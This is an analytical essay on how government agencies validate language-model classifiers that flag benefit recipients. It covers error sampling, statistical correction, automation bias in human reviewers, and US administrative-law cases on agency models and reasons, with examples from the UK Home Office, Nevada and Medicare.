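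An average can also hide a group for which the model works badly. In the invented run, 1,000 of the flagged files consist mostly of scanned handwriting, and only 300 of those flags are right. Among the other 5,750, 4,200 are right. Precision is therefore 30 percent in the first group, 73 percent in the second and 67 percent overall. A random sample of 300 would include only about 44 handwritten files, enough to suggest a problem but too few to measure it well. If the agency instead drew 150 files from each group, it could estimate precision for the handwritten files at between about 23 and 37 percent. To estimate overall precision, it must then weight the two results by the size of each group, because a simple average would give 52 percent instead of 67.

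A system will probably make more errors on handwritten files, but it may also make more on files in Spanish, files from one regional office, or files about owners who spend months in hospital. If the people in the group with more errors largely share a national origin or a disability, the agency also has a discrimination problem.

### When the people checking disagree

So far the example has assumed that the staff reading is correct. But two experienced reviewers will sometimes read the same file differently, particularly when an owner divides the year between two homes. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 300 flags. Both confirm 180, both reject 80, and they disagree on the other 40, so their raw agreement is 260 out of 300, or 87 percent.

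Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each reviewer confirmed 200 of the 300 flags, and two people confirming at that rate at random would agree on about 56 percent of files. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement from actual agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. Here, kappa is (0.867 − 0.556)/(1 − 0.556), or 0.70. A low score usually indicates a gap in the codebook.

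The agency still needs to settle the labels on the 40 disputed files, and it shouldn't assume that the other 260 are right just because two reviewers agreed. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes sending a random sample of files to an adjudicator, who has the authority to settle the label. Disputed files get a higher chance of selection, but files on which the reviewers agreed must have some chance too.

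In a simplified example, a supervisor reads all 40 disputed files and confirms 20 flags, which brings the total to 200. The supervisor then reads a random fifth of the 260 agreed files to look for errors that both reviewers made. This sample includes 36 of the 180 files whose flags both reviewers confirmed. If three of those 36 turn out to be eligible, each one stands for five files, so about 15 of the 180 were probably wrong. The estimate of correct flags falls from 200 to 185 out of 300, or 62 percent.

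Chew and Williams tested their full method on simulated sets of 50,000 items. Two coders labelled a random 5,000 items in each set, and an adjudicator settled 1,250 of those, or 500 in the hardest version. The researchers set the strength of the relationship between the true labels and another variable at 1, then tested how well each method estimated it. Estimates from the automated labels alone, from a single coder, or from the automated labels corrected by the coders' majority vote were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and their 95 percent intervals never contained the true value. Majority voting failed because the same hard items misled both coders. For the methods that relied on adjudicated items, the intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

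These results depend on the adjudicator being right and on someone having recorded each file's chance of selection. An agency that relies on hunches to pick files for review can't apply the correction afterwards. For a benefits programme, the adjudicator should be the official who approved the codebook, or someone that official has trained.

### How model errors distort totals and comparisons

An agency often uses a run to make general claims, such as that a certain share of recipients are ineligible or that one kind of recipient breaks the rules more often than another. Random errors might blur such comparisons without creating many false differences, but Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Hacking* that model errors can distort them more seriously.

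One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, collecting 13 million labels. It used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those that human labels supported. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses and the smallest for about half. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62 percent of the time. The errors included missing a real difference, reversing its direction and reporting one that did not exist.

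High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions, which occurred half the time on one task despite an F1 score of 0.93. For several tasks and models, the results were worse than random errors would have produced at the same score, so the mistakes probably fell more heavily on some groups than on others. An agency that reports only an overall accuracy figure would miss that pattern. Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often the model's errors led to wrong conclusions, so agreement among an agency's own staff can't replace a test of the model.

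By choosing among the available models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could deliberately make a false difference look statistically significant for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where none existed, and could reverse the direction of a real difference in 68.3 percent of cases. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first figure to 69.7 percent. An official who wants to show that a disfavoured group of grantees fails its obligations could try prompts until one produced that result, and every prompt might look reasonable. The recommended remedy is to fix the model and prompt in advance and report every combination tried.

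The strongest models in that study were GPT-4o and open models with around 70 billion parameters, all old by late 2026. Risk fell as models became more capable, so 31 percent is probably too high for a current system, although rewording a prompt still changes some labels. The 31 percent also applies to conclusions about groups, not to the chance that a particular household's label is wrong.

### Correcting a total with a small human sample

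Prediction-powered inference is a good statistical method for correcting a biased total. The agency takes the share of files the model flagged and adjusts it by the average difference between human answers and the model's labels in a random sample.

In the home-repair run, the model flagged 13.5 percent of all files. Staff read 500 files drawn at random from all 50,000 and found 22 wrong flags and five missed households, so the model had overcounted by 17 in 500, or 3.4 percentage points. Subtracting this gives 10.1 percent, very close to the true 10 percent. The margin of error is about 2.0 points either way, compared with about 2.6 using the 500 human answers alone, so the model's labels add information even though they are biased.

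*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, with an adjustable weight on the model's labels. For any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased, and a good choice of weight makes it at least as precise as the human sample alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping the model's probability for each possible label, rather than only its most likely label, can make the corrected estimate more efficient.

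Baumann and colleagues were less enthusiastic after testing 21 combinations of sampling and correction. Corrections brought false findings down to the expected level, but they raised the share of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-finding rate of around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for the uncorrected mixture. These results don't really conflict with the theory, because the uncorrected mixture found more real differences partly by finding more differences of every kind. The practical lesson for an agency is to get the human labels first, since the model's labels are safe to use only with them.

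Even a good correction adjusts the total without correcting the individual labels. After reading 500 files, the agency can tell Congress that about 5,000 households are ineligible, with a margin of error, but it still doesn't know which 2,250 of the 6,750 flagged households qualify. Chew and Williams say that, in the applications they have in mind, the aim is often not to classify every record correctly. But a household that receives a letter cares mostly about whether its own record is right.

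### What courts have asked of agency models

No statute sets a maximum error rate for a language-model classifier. The nearest precedents concern models that predict pollution, and the two most useful come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the Environmental Protection Agency used a laboratory test to decide when waste from aluminium smelters was safe to bury. The test simulated an ordinary municipal landfill, where other rubbish would dilute the waste. The company that treated nearly all of the smelter waste buried it alone, in highly alkaline conditions that let the toxic chemicals dissolve. Liquid from the real site contained 2,228 milligrams of fluoride per litre, against a limit of 48 under the test. The agency admitted that the test was not a good model for these conditions but kept using it.

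The court struck down the standard because a model is arbitrary if it "bears no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent". The court accepted that a model need not fit every application perfectly and that an agency need not justify it separately for every chemical. But if someone challenges the model, the agency must give a full analytical defence, and this agency had given none.

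Under that ruling, an agency would gain little by never checking its flags and so never learning that a third are wrong, because the opinion repeats an earlier holding that an agency "retains a duty to examine key assumptions" when it explains its rule. The opinion also cites a case in which the D.C. Circuit set aside a rule because the agency had applied a model of how gases spread to a chemical that was solid at the relevant temperature. Using a classifier that works on typed letters to sort scanned handwriting is a similar mistake, and checking errors by subgroup would reveal it.

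In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), the court reviewed pollution limits that the Environmental Protection Agency had set by projecting how much each state's power plants would run in 2007. In Michigan and West Virginia, the plants had already run more than that in 1998. The court accepted the agency's general reliance on its computer model and acknowledged that the forecasts might be right. But the agency had never explained why it chose those growth rates over others it had used to estimate costs, so the court sent the rates back for an explanation. The dispute over the agency's answer returned to the court in 2004.

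An agency could lose on the same reasoning if its own records contradicted the model's labels. If 900 of the flagged households had passed a home inspection in the previous month, the agency would have to explain why it relied on the model instead. It might have a good reason, such as that the inspectors never asked about residence, but it would have to give that reason when it made the decision.

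The government's best reply is *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed limits on owning several broadcasters or newspapers in one market after concluding, from poor data, that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. The appeals court told it to determine the effect, through new research if necessary, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Agencies rarely have perfect data, and the APA does not generally require them to conduct or commission studies. A court asks only whether the agency acted within a "zone of reasonableness" and reasonably explained its decision.

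An agency that used an unvalidated classifier would rely heavily on that language, and a court that read it literally might accept that no statute required a sample of 300. But the commission had acknowledged the gaps in its data and repeatedly asked the public for more, and nobody had produced evidence that the change would do harm. It was also predicting how a market would behave, and no one could look up the answer. The home-repair agency, by contrast, already holds the files that would show whether its flags are right.

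Bolinder, whose wider argument favours agencies, describes a similar distinction in an earlier Supreme Court decision, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). An agency that fails to obtain or analyse readily available data can be acting arbitrarily, but a court can't demand data that nobody can obtain. Data that takes fifty hours of reading to collect is readily available on almost any view. An agency would have a stronger defence under *Prometheus* if it had checked 300 files, reported the interval and admitted that it couldn't measure precision for some small groups.

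A "rational relationship" is easy to show, though, and the home-repair classifier would probably qualify, since a flagged household is nearly seven times as likely to be ineligible as one picked at random. The agency could even argue that, because 67 percent of flags are right, each flagged household is more likely than not to be ineligible, which is all that many civil cases require. That argument fails for the handwritten files, where only 30 percent of flags are right. For the rest, it overlooks that the agency can check the file itself. A judge reviewing one household's letter would compare it with that household's utility bills, and an explanation that the bills contradict fails under *State Farm* no matter how well the model did on everyone else.

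### Sampling in Medicare repayments

Agencies sometimes recover money by extrapolating from a sample of claims. In *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991), Medicare suspected that three home-care providers had billed for services it didn't cover. Reading every paid claim would have taken too long, so auditors drew random samples of 200, 200 and 320 claims, worked out the share that Medicare should not have paid, and applied that share to all the claims. The providers initially owed about $47,000, $138,000 and more than $1.5 million, but successful appeals over sampled claims reduced these amounts.

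The D.C. Circuit upheld the method. It reasoned that small errors in both directions would tend to balance out, and that a provider could contest each sampled denial as well as the statistics. Medicare had also kept its individual review of claims before payment, and the court noted that replacing that review with sampling would have been inconsistent with the statute.

The balancing argument works because a single provider had thousands of claims. If the sample slightly overstated one group of errors and understated another, the same provider lost from one mistake and gained from the other. In the home-repair run, a household that wrongly loses its payment gets nothing back when the model fails to flag an ineligible neighbour. The Medicare auditors also used sampling to estimate a debt, and people examined each sampled claim, whereas a classifier processes every file and no person has to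 examine any of them.

The providers cited rulings that stopped the government from using presumptions where the Social Security Act required a decision about each person. The court distinguished those presumptions from a pattern of overbilling found in one provider's own claims. Labeling every household with a second address as living elsewhere is much closer to a presumption.

*Chaves* also relied on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled in *Loper Bright*. The Court said it was not reopening past decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, so Medicare's sampling is probably safe. An agency that wanted to use the method in a new programme would have to persuade a judge that its own statute permits it.

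The Medicare practice does show that the government knows how to do this work. In *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells its contractors how to draw a representative sample that gives an unbiased estimate. One of those contractors, Noridian, explains in *Extrapolation* that a statistician must carry out the sampling method. An agency that asked a contractor to prove an overpayment this way, but ended grants based on unchecked labels, would have an inconsistency to explain.

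### How strict the review should be

Lawyers disagree about how closely judges should review any of this. In *Thin rationality review*, Harvard law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule make the best-known case for light review. They argue that agencies always decide with too little time, money and information, so a rational agency may have good reason to choose a method it knows is inaccurate. The APA requires only that the agency act on reasons, they say, and a lack of resources to find out more can be one. They add that *State Farm* is unusual, since agencies lost only five of the 64 arbitrariness challenges that the Supreme Court decided on the merits from its 1982 term onwards.

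In *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, Bolinder (2026) reaches a similar view from the history of the phrase "arbitrary or capricious". Judges before 1946 set aside an agency's choice only if it looked like a whim, and Bolinder would keep that standard. He thinks *State Farm* stated the right test but applied it too strictly to the agency's reasons for giving up on automatic seat belts. He wants courts to first settle the legal questions that *Loper Bright* gave to judges, and to be strict on those.

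Light judicial review would help an agency that had measured its error and chosen a plan. The home-repair agency could write that reading all 50,000 files would take more than 8,000 hours, that it expected a third of its flags to be wrong, and that it had delayed every cut-off for 60 days so that households could reply. A judge who would have preferred a different plan might well uphold this one, as Gersen and Vermeule would certainly urge.

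The argument helps an agency much less if it measured nothing, because it can't say that it accepted a known risk of error for the sake of speed. It could still claim it lacked time, but that is hard to believe when the check takes 50 hours and the run affects 6,750 households. Bolinder's position is no better for the agency. If Congress promised the money to owners who live in their houses, cutting off an owner who does is hard to defend as a policy choice. One of the older cases he relies on required courts to accept an official's finding of fact unless it was arbitrary, capricious or "unsupported by evidence", and a wrong flag may have no evidence behind it.

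In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that courts should apply stricter review when Congress left the agency broad value judgments, when the AI did substantive work instead of finding or summarising documents, and when the subject touches rights or safety. One of their reasons is that models can state false things confidently. Both work at Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that tracks and litigates over federal action.

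These factors give a mixed result for the home-repair run. The statute is narrow, which favors lighter review, but the label plays a substantive role and a household's subsidy may count as a right. The factors also don't distinguish a classifier with 67 percent precision from one with 99 percent, or from one that nobody has tested. The omission is understandable because Orbea and Froude are writing about regulations, which often have no right answer to measure errors against. But for bulk labels, it leaves out the most useful evidence a judge could have.

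A sensible middle course is for courts to trust an agency's labels to the extent that the agency has tested them. If it has measured precision on a random sample, checked the groups where errors are most likely and explained why the remaining error is acceptable, ordinary *State Farm* review is enough, and a judge shouldn't demand a better model. If it has done none of this, its labels are untested claims about thousands of people, and a court has little reason to defer to them. This doesn't require a new doctrine, since agencies already have to defend the models they use under *Columbia Falls* and *Appalachian Power*.

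### What a precision of 67 percent can support

None of these cases sets a tolerable error rate, and a single number would be a mistake because the answer depends partly on what staff would have done without the model. If two trained employees reading the same 300 files from scratch would have wrongly cut off one eligible household in ten, the model's error rate of one in three flags should be compared with that figure. Few agencies know how often their own staff are wrong, and the sample drawn to test the model is an inexpensive way to find out.

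Whether the error rate is tolerable also depends on what happens to a household after the model flags it. If the agency ended all 6,750 flagged subsidies, 67 percent precision would be very poor, because 2,250 families who qualify would lose money for repairs. The same precision is excellent for choosing which files to open, because about two in three flagged households are ineligible, compared with one in ten households overall. Reading all 6,750 flagged files at ten minutes each would take 1,125 hours, about four weeks for seven people, compared with 8,333 hours for the whole programme. The 500 ineligible households that the model missed would keep their payments unless the agency also sampled the unflagged files.

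## Putting human review where it changes outcomes

The home-repair classifier wrongly flags 2,250 households that qualify for their money, and the agency can separate them from the 4,500 it flags correctly only by having people read the files. Lawyers disagree about whether the APA requires a person to reason through each case, but an agency that knows a third of its flags are wrong has a practical reason to pay for reviewers. It has to decide which files they read, whether they see the model's label first, how long they get and whether their disagreement stops the letter from going out.

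### What each kind of review costs

A reviewer can read a household's file in 10 minutes. Deciding the case also requires checking for missing documents, comparing the evidence with the codebook and writing down the reason for the decision, so 20 minutes is more realistic.

| Files that staff read | Number | Hours | Errors that a perfect reader would correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of flagged files | 300 | 100 | About 100 wrong flags |
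| Every flagged file | 6,750 | 2,250 | All 2,250 wrong flags |
| Every file in the programme | 50,000 | About 16,700 | All 2,250 wrong flags and the 500 ineligible households that the model missed |

Reading every flagged file takes slightly more than one employee's working year, or one hour for each eligible household it protects. Reading the other 43,250 files as well would take another 14,400 hours and find 500 ineligible households, at about 29 hours each, and the model would then save no reading time. If staff read only a random sample, about 2,150 eligible households would still get a letter. For cutting off payments, reading every flagged file is the obvious choice.

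### How people respond to a model's answer

Reviewers make mistakes, and a model's answer can cause them. In the experiment closest to benefits work, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and averaged 49 percent. The other 94 saw a simulated chatbot's suggestion beside each question and averaged 70 percent. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

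The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions by comparing answers to 35 questions for which some participants saw one. Caseworkers without help got 38 percent of these questions right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points. The drop was largest on the easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30, so many people gave up answers they would have got right alone.

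The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy, and they followed an inaccurate chatbot about as often as an accurate one. They also rejected good advice, scoring only 65 percent on hard questions even when the chatbot was always right. But the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Agency staff should do better if they have the utility bills and the time to check the model's answer against them.

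Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, who scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older mammogram study in which a wrong suggestion from a supposed AI product cut correct readings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

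Reviewers may find it especially hard to correct a machine's mistake when the mistake is harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as either human or AI. When the score was too low, the experts' revised scores were 22 percent further from the fair score with the AI label than with the human one. A flag on a benefits file is also a harsh judgment, and it affects the household's income.

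The evidence shown with an answer matters too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

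In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer 65 percent of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 decisions when none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so the sources may not fully explain the difference. Still, if home-repair reviewers gave way to the model at the same rate, 2,250 wrong flags would produce about 800 wrong letters, or nearly 1,500 if the model's evidence always looked convincing.

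Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results for sources in an earlier experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The two experiments are compatible, since a source helps readers who notice that it does not support the answer and misleads those who wrongly think it does. This gives agencies a reason to withhold the generated rationale from reviewers and give them page numbers to look up.

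### When to show the label

Hiding the label until the reviewer has decided is sensible but not enough. In the Chanda experiment, physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, yet they gave up about a third of their correct ones when the model was wrong. The agency should therefore lock the reviewer's first answer. If it conflicts with the label, a second person, ideally whoever settles disputed readings of the codebook, should decide the case. If reviewers judged every flagged file correctly, they would disagree with the model 2,250 times, and the second readings would take another 750 hours.

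Hiding the label also fails if reviewers know that every file in their pile was flagged. The agency could mix in 2,250 unflagged files chosen at random, which would take another 750 hours to review. About half of the households in the combined pile would be ineligible, so reviewers could not guess a household's eligibility from the fact that its file was in the pile. The whole design would take 3,750 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to read every file. An agency that can't spare those hours could hide the labels on a few hundred files and use the results to check its ordinary review.

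In a long file, the model may find a change-of-address form that a tired reader overlooked, so hiding its label permanently could lose useful evidence. Showing the label after the first answer lets the second reader consider that form together with the reviewer's reasons.

None of this helps if the reviewer can't stop a letter. In the humanities case, the acting chairman objected and the DOGE staffers overruled him. If a reviewer marks a case "eligible," the agency should hold the letter until someone with authority records a reason for sending it. Confirming a flag should take as much work as rejecting one. Busy reviewers will confirm too often if they can confirm with a click but have to write a paragraph to reject.

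### Asylum summaries, unemployment appeals and Medicare approvals

In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that decision-makers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. That implies roughly 49 minutes per case instead of 72, which is still substantial.

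Technical specialists had read every summary first and withdrawn 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. This review was effective, but it meant the pilot could not show whether decision-makers would have caught those errors themselves. The 23 minutes also covers only the decision-makers' time. Of those who used the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in the information. Some interviewees complained that the summaries lacked references to specific parts of the transcript. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

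The Home Office found no effect on decision quality in a sample of cases, and no interviewee felt that the summaries had influenced a decision. The interviews are weak evidence, given that the Los Angeles caseworkers were such poor judges of their chatbot. The pilot was also small, with 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group, and participants logged their own data.

By spring 2026 the Home Office had still not put the summaries into operational use, according to *Asylum*, its written answer to Parliament. All asylum decision-makers can use a companion tool that searches policy on applicants' home countries, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, a critique by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The minister, Norris (2026), stressed in the same written answer that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. But both tools create new text for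 the decision-maker instead of indexing the source, according to a legal opinion quoted by EIN, a British immigration-law site. A summary that leaves out a threat against the applicant could therefore affect the result even though a person decides.

Nevada has gone further by having a Google system draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a technology award, presents the project as a response to limited staff and claimants waiting for decisions. The law journal Fordham IPLJ (2024) reported that the state expected each ruling to take five minutes instead of three hours. Windows Central warned in its headline that such savings would happen only if the review was "very cursory".

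Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports officials' more modest claim that the process had become four times faster. That would cut three hours to 45 minutes, which is enough time to check a draft against the evidence. Five minutes would be too short for anyone who had not heard the case. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch, and that the agency was rolling the tool out in March 2026 and requiring human verification. The delay is a good sign because it means somebody measured the tool's accuracy and acted on the result.

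A Colorado trial shows why an agency should be careful about comparing a new tool with its own past work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a small model that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits and their employers. Eight adjudicators prepared 788 sets of questions for real past claims, using the model only in some weeks. Quality reviewers who did not know where the drafts came from preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the state had originally sent by 54 to 31 percent, and all eight adjudicators called the tool useful.

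Adjudicators who used the tool produced no better questions on average and saved only four seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Their unaided work in the trial was also better than the historical questions, perhaps because they had no backlog or knew that researchers were watching. However, the two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they had missed wrote better questions with it, which closed a gap with their colleagues. If the trial had not included unaided weeks, Colorado could easily have credited the model with the whole improvement over past practice.

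Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme puts human review in the right place but gives its contractors a bad incentive. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies assess the requests with tools that can include AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim, but lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That penalty applies only when patients appeal, and someone in pain may go without treatment instead.

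Within weeks, CMS was warning the contractors. It told one that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and another that its denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. In June, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients had called the trial "horrendous". Hospitals in Washington State told their association that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

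The EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the records, says they show widespread delays and denials of care. Hanson, who read the warning letters, notes that they do not establish that patients lost medically necessary treatment. Rates of approval, denial and appeal could help settle this, but members of Congress were still requesting them in a June letter released by Rep. DelBene's office (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much the required review accomplishes without knowing what share of proposed denials clinicians reject. In November 2026 WISeR was still running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

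### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally cannot do the checking that such policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who signs off. That person takes the blame for errors, and the agency never has to show that the tool was fit for the job. Green would require agencies to justify using the tool at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

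A related problem arises when the tool is more accurate than its reviewers. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the hypothetical example of a system that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80 percent correctly, which makes it unclear how the doctors could know when to overrule the system. According to the article, human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate in tasks where AI exceeds human expertise. This matters less for the home-repair programme, where a reviewer can see bills that the model misread and phone the owner. It would matter more if classifiers became as accurate as careful staff, and the agency would then have to measure whether review was helping.

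The best reply to Green is that some kinds of review do catch errors. The Home Office's specialists found the faulty summaries. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The rating would stay green if all the models made the same mistake.

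Green's criticism holds for a rule that only requires a person to review the output. It is weaker against an agency that tests its reviewers, as Green also proposes. The home-repair agency could add 100 files with known answers and deliberately wrong labels to the pile and count how many the reviewers corrected. Reading them would take about 33 hours. If the reviewers missed half, the agency would know before it sent any letters, and no household would lose money because of the test.

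### Signs that nobody is really reviewing

The clearest sign of whether review changes outcomes is the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject. The random sample put the classifier's precision between 61 and 72 percent, so careful reviewers should reject roughly 28 to 39 percent of its flags. If they reject 1 percent, at least 2,180 eligible households will get letters. With a classifier that had 99 percent precision, careful reviewers would reject about 1 percent, so the agency needs its own blind readings to know what rate to expect. It should also compare reviewers with one another. If files are assigned at random and one person rejects 2 percent while another rejects 35 percent, at least one of them is not applying the codebook.

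Time per file is another sign. Two people who clear 6,750 files in a 40-hour week have 43 seconds for each, about as long as the Los Angeles caseworkers spent on a multiple-choice question. That is enough for some files, such as one with a letter in which the owner gives a new address in another state. But nobody can compare a year of utility bills with an inspector's notes in that time. The median is more informative than the average, because a few files that took an hour can raise the average even when hundreds took ten seconds. Reviewers also speed up as they tire. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent less time on each question as their test went on, and it had only 45 questions.

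A supervisor can also ask reviewers to explain their decisions by choosing ten flags they confirmed, removing the label and the generated rationale, and asking which document shows that the owner lives elsewhere. A good reviewer might not remember the household but could find the document again. If the reviewer can only repeat the model's rationale, the agency should treat the file as unread and have someone else decide it before sending a letter.

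## Giving reasons that were the actual reasons

A reviewer who has read a household's file can name the document showing that the owner lives elsewhere. The agency has to put that reason in the decision, because a court judges the decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. A classifier can produce a fluent explanation for every file with almost no effort, so the home-repair agency could have 6,750 explanations on record and no official who relied on any of them.

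### The *Chenery* rule

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders, and explained that it was applying principles the courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principles. The commission might have reached the same result under its own statutory powers, but the Court would not uphold the decision on that basis because the commission had not relied on those powers.

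The commission then made the same decision again, this time relying on the statute and its own experience with reorganisations, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. The Court added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that judges are not "compelled to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action". The managers had won the first case but lost the benefit of their shares. A van service that wins on *Chenery* may likewise receive a second letter ending its grant for a better reason. The first win helps a service like the dialysis one most, because officials who have to write a proper reason may finally open the table of passengers' ages.

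*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) restated the rule. In 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Her memo relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was unlawful. A trial judge found that explanation inadequate and gave the department time to improve it. Nine months after Duke's decision, a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, left it in place and added policy reasons.

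The Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons. An agency whose explanation fails can either explain more fully what it was thinking at the time or make a new decision, with whatever procedure that requires. Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision and so could not go beyond Duke's reasons. The government argued that the bar on after-the-fact reasons applied only to lawyers in court, but the majority applied it to the agency's own officials too. Duke's reasons failed because the memo had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how far people had relied on the programme.

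If the home-repair agency cuts off a household because of a label and the owner sues, staff may open the file for the first time and find a change-of-address form. The form may well be a good reason to stop the payments, but staff can't use it to defend the letter they already sent. To rely on it, they would have to withdraw the letter and decide again. The same rule applies to explanations a model generates after the decision. If an agency terminated 412 van services and had a chatbot write a reason for each one after being sued, none of those reasons would count, however plausible.

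### When the stated reason is a pretext

*Chenery* deals with reasons an agency gives too late, but an agency can also give a reason at the time of its decision that isn't the real one. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

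In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the evidence could have supported adding a citizenship question to the census as a policy choice. Five justices still sent the decision back to the agency because its explanation, that the data would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, seemed "contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts need not be more naive than ordinary citizens, and that requiring agencies to give reasons would mean little if they could invent them.

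Agencies rarely lose because their stated reason was not the actual one. The Court accepted that officials arrive with policy preferences and that a sound stated reason is enough even if the official also had unstated ones. Judges normally look behind the stated reason only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Ross lost because an unusually full record contradicted his explanation.

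Bulk determinations can leave that kind of record, since the prompt, the spreadsheet and the letters can be compared. If the spreadsheet shows that officials sorted recipients by one test and the letter gives another, as happened with the humanities grants, a challenger may not need to prove what anyone was thinking. The doctrine fits badly where an official honestly believes that the generated rationale explains the label, because that is not bad faith. The challenger would have to argue instead that the rationale has no support in the file, or that no official ever acted on it.

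### How short an explanation can be

When an agency denies a written request, section 555(e) of the APA requires only prompt notice and "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency can omit the statement if it is affirming an earlier denial or the reason is obvious. The section would cover a household that applied for repairs and was turned down, but it does not strictly cover the van services' letters, because the agency ended those grants on its own initiative rather than denying a request. For those terminations, the duty to explain comes from arbitrary-and-capricious review, and federal grant regulations separately provide that a termination notice should include the reasons.

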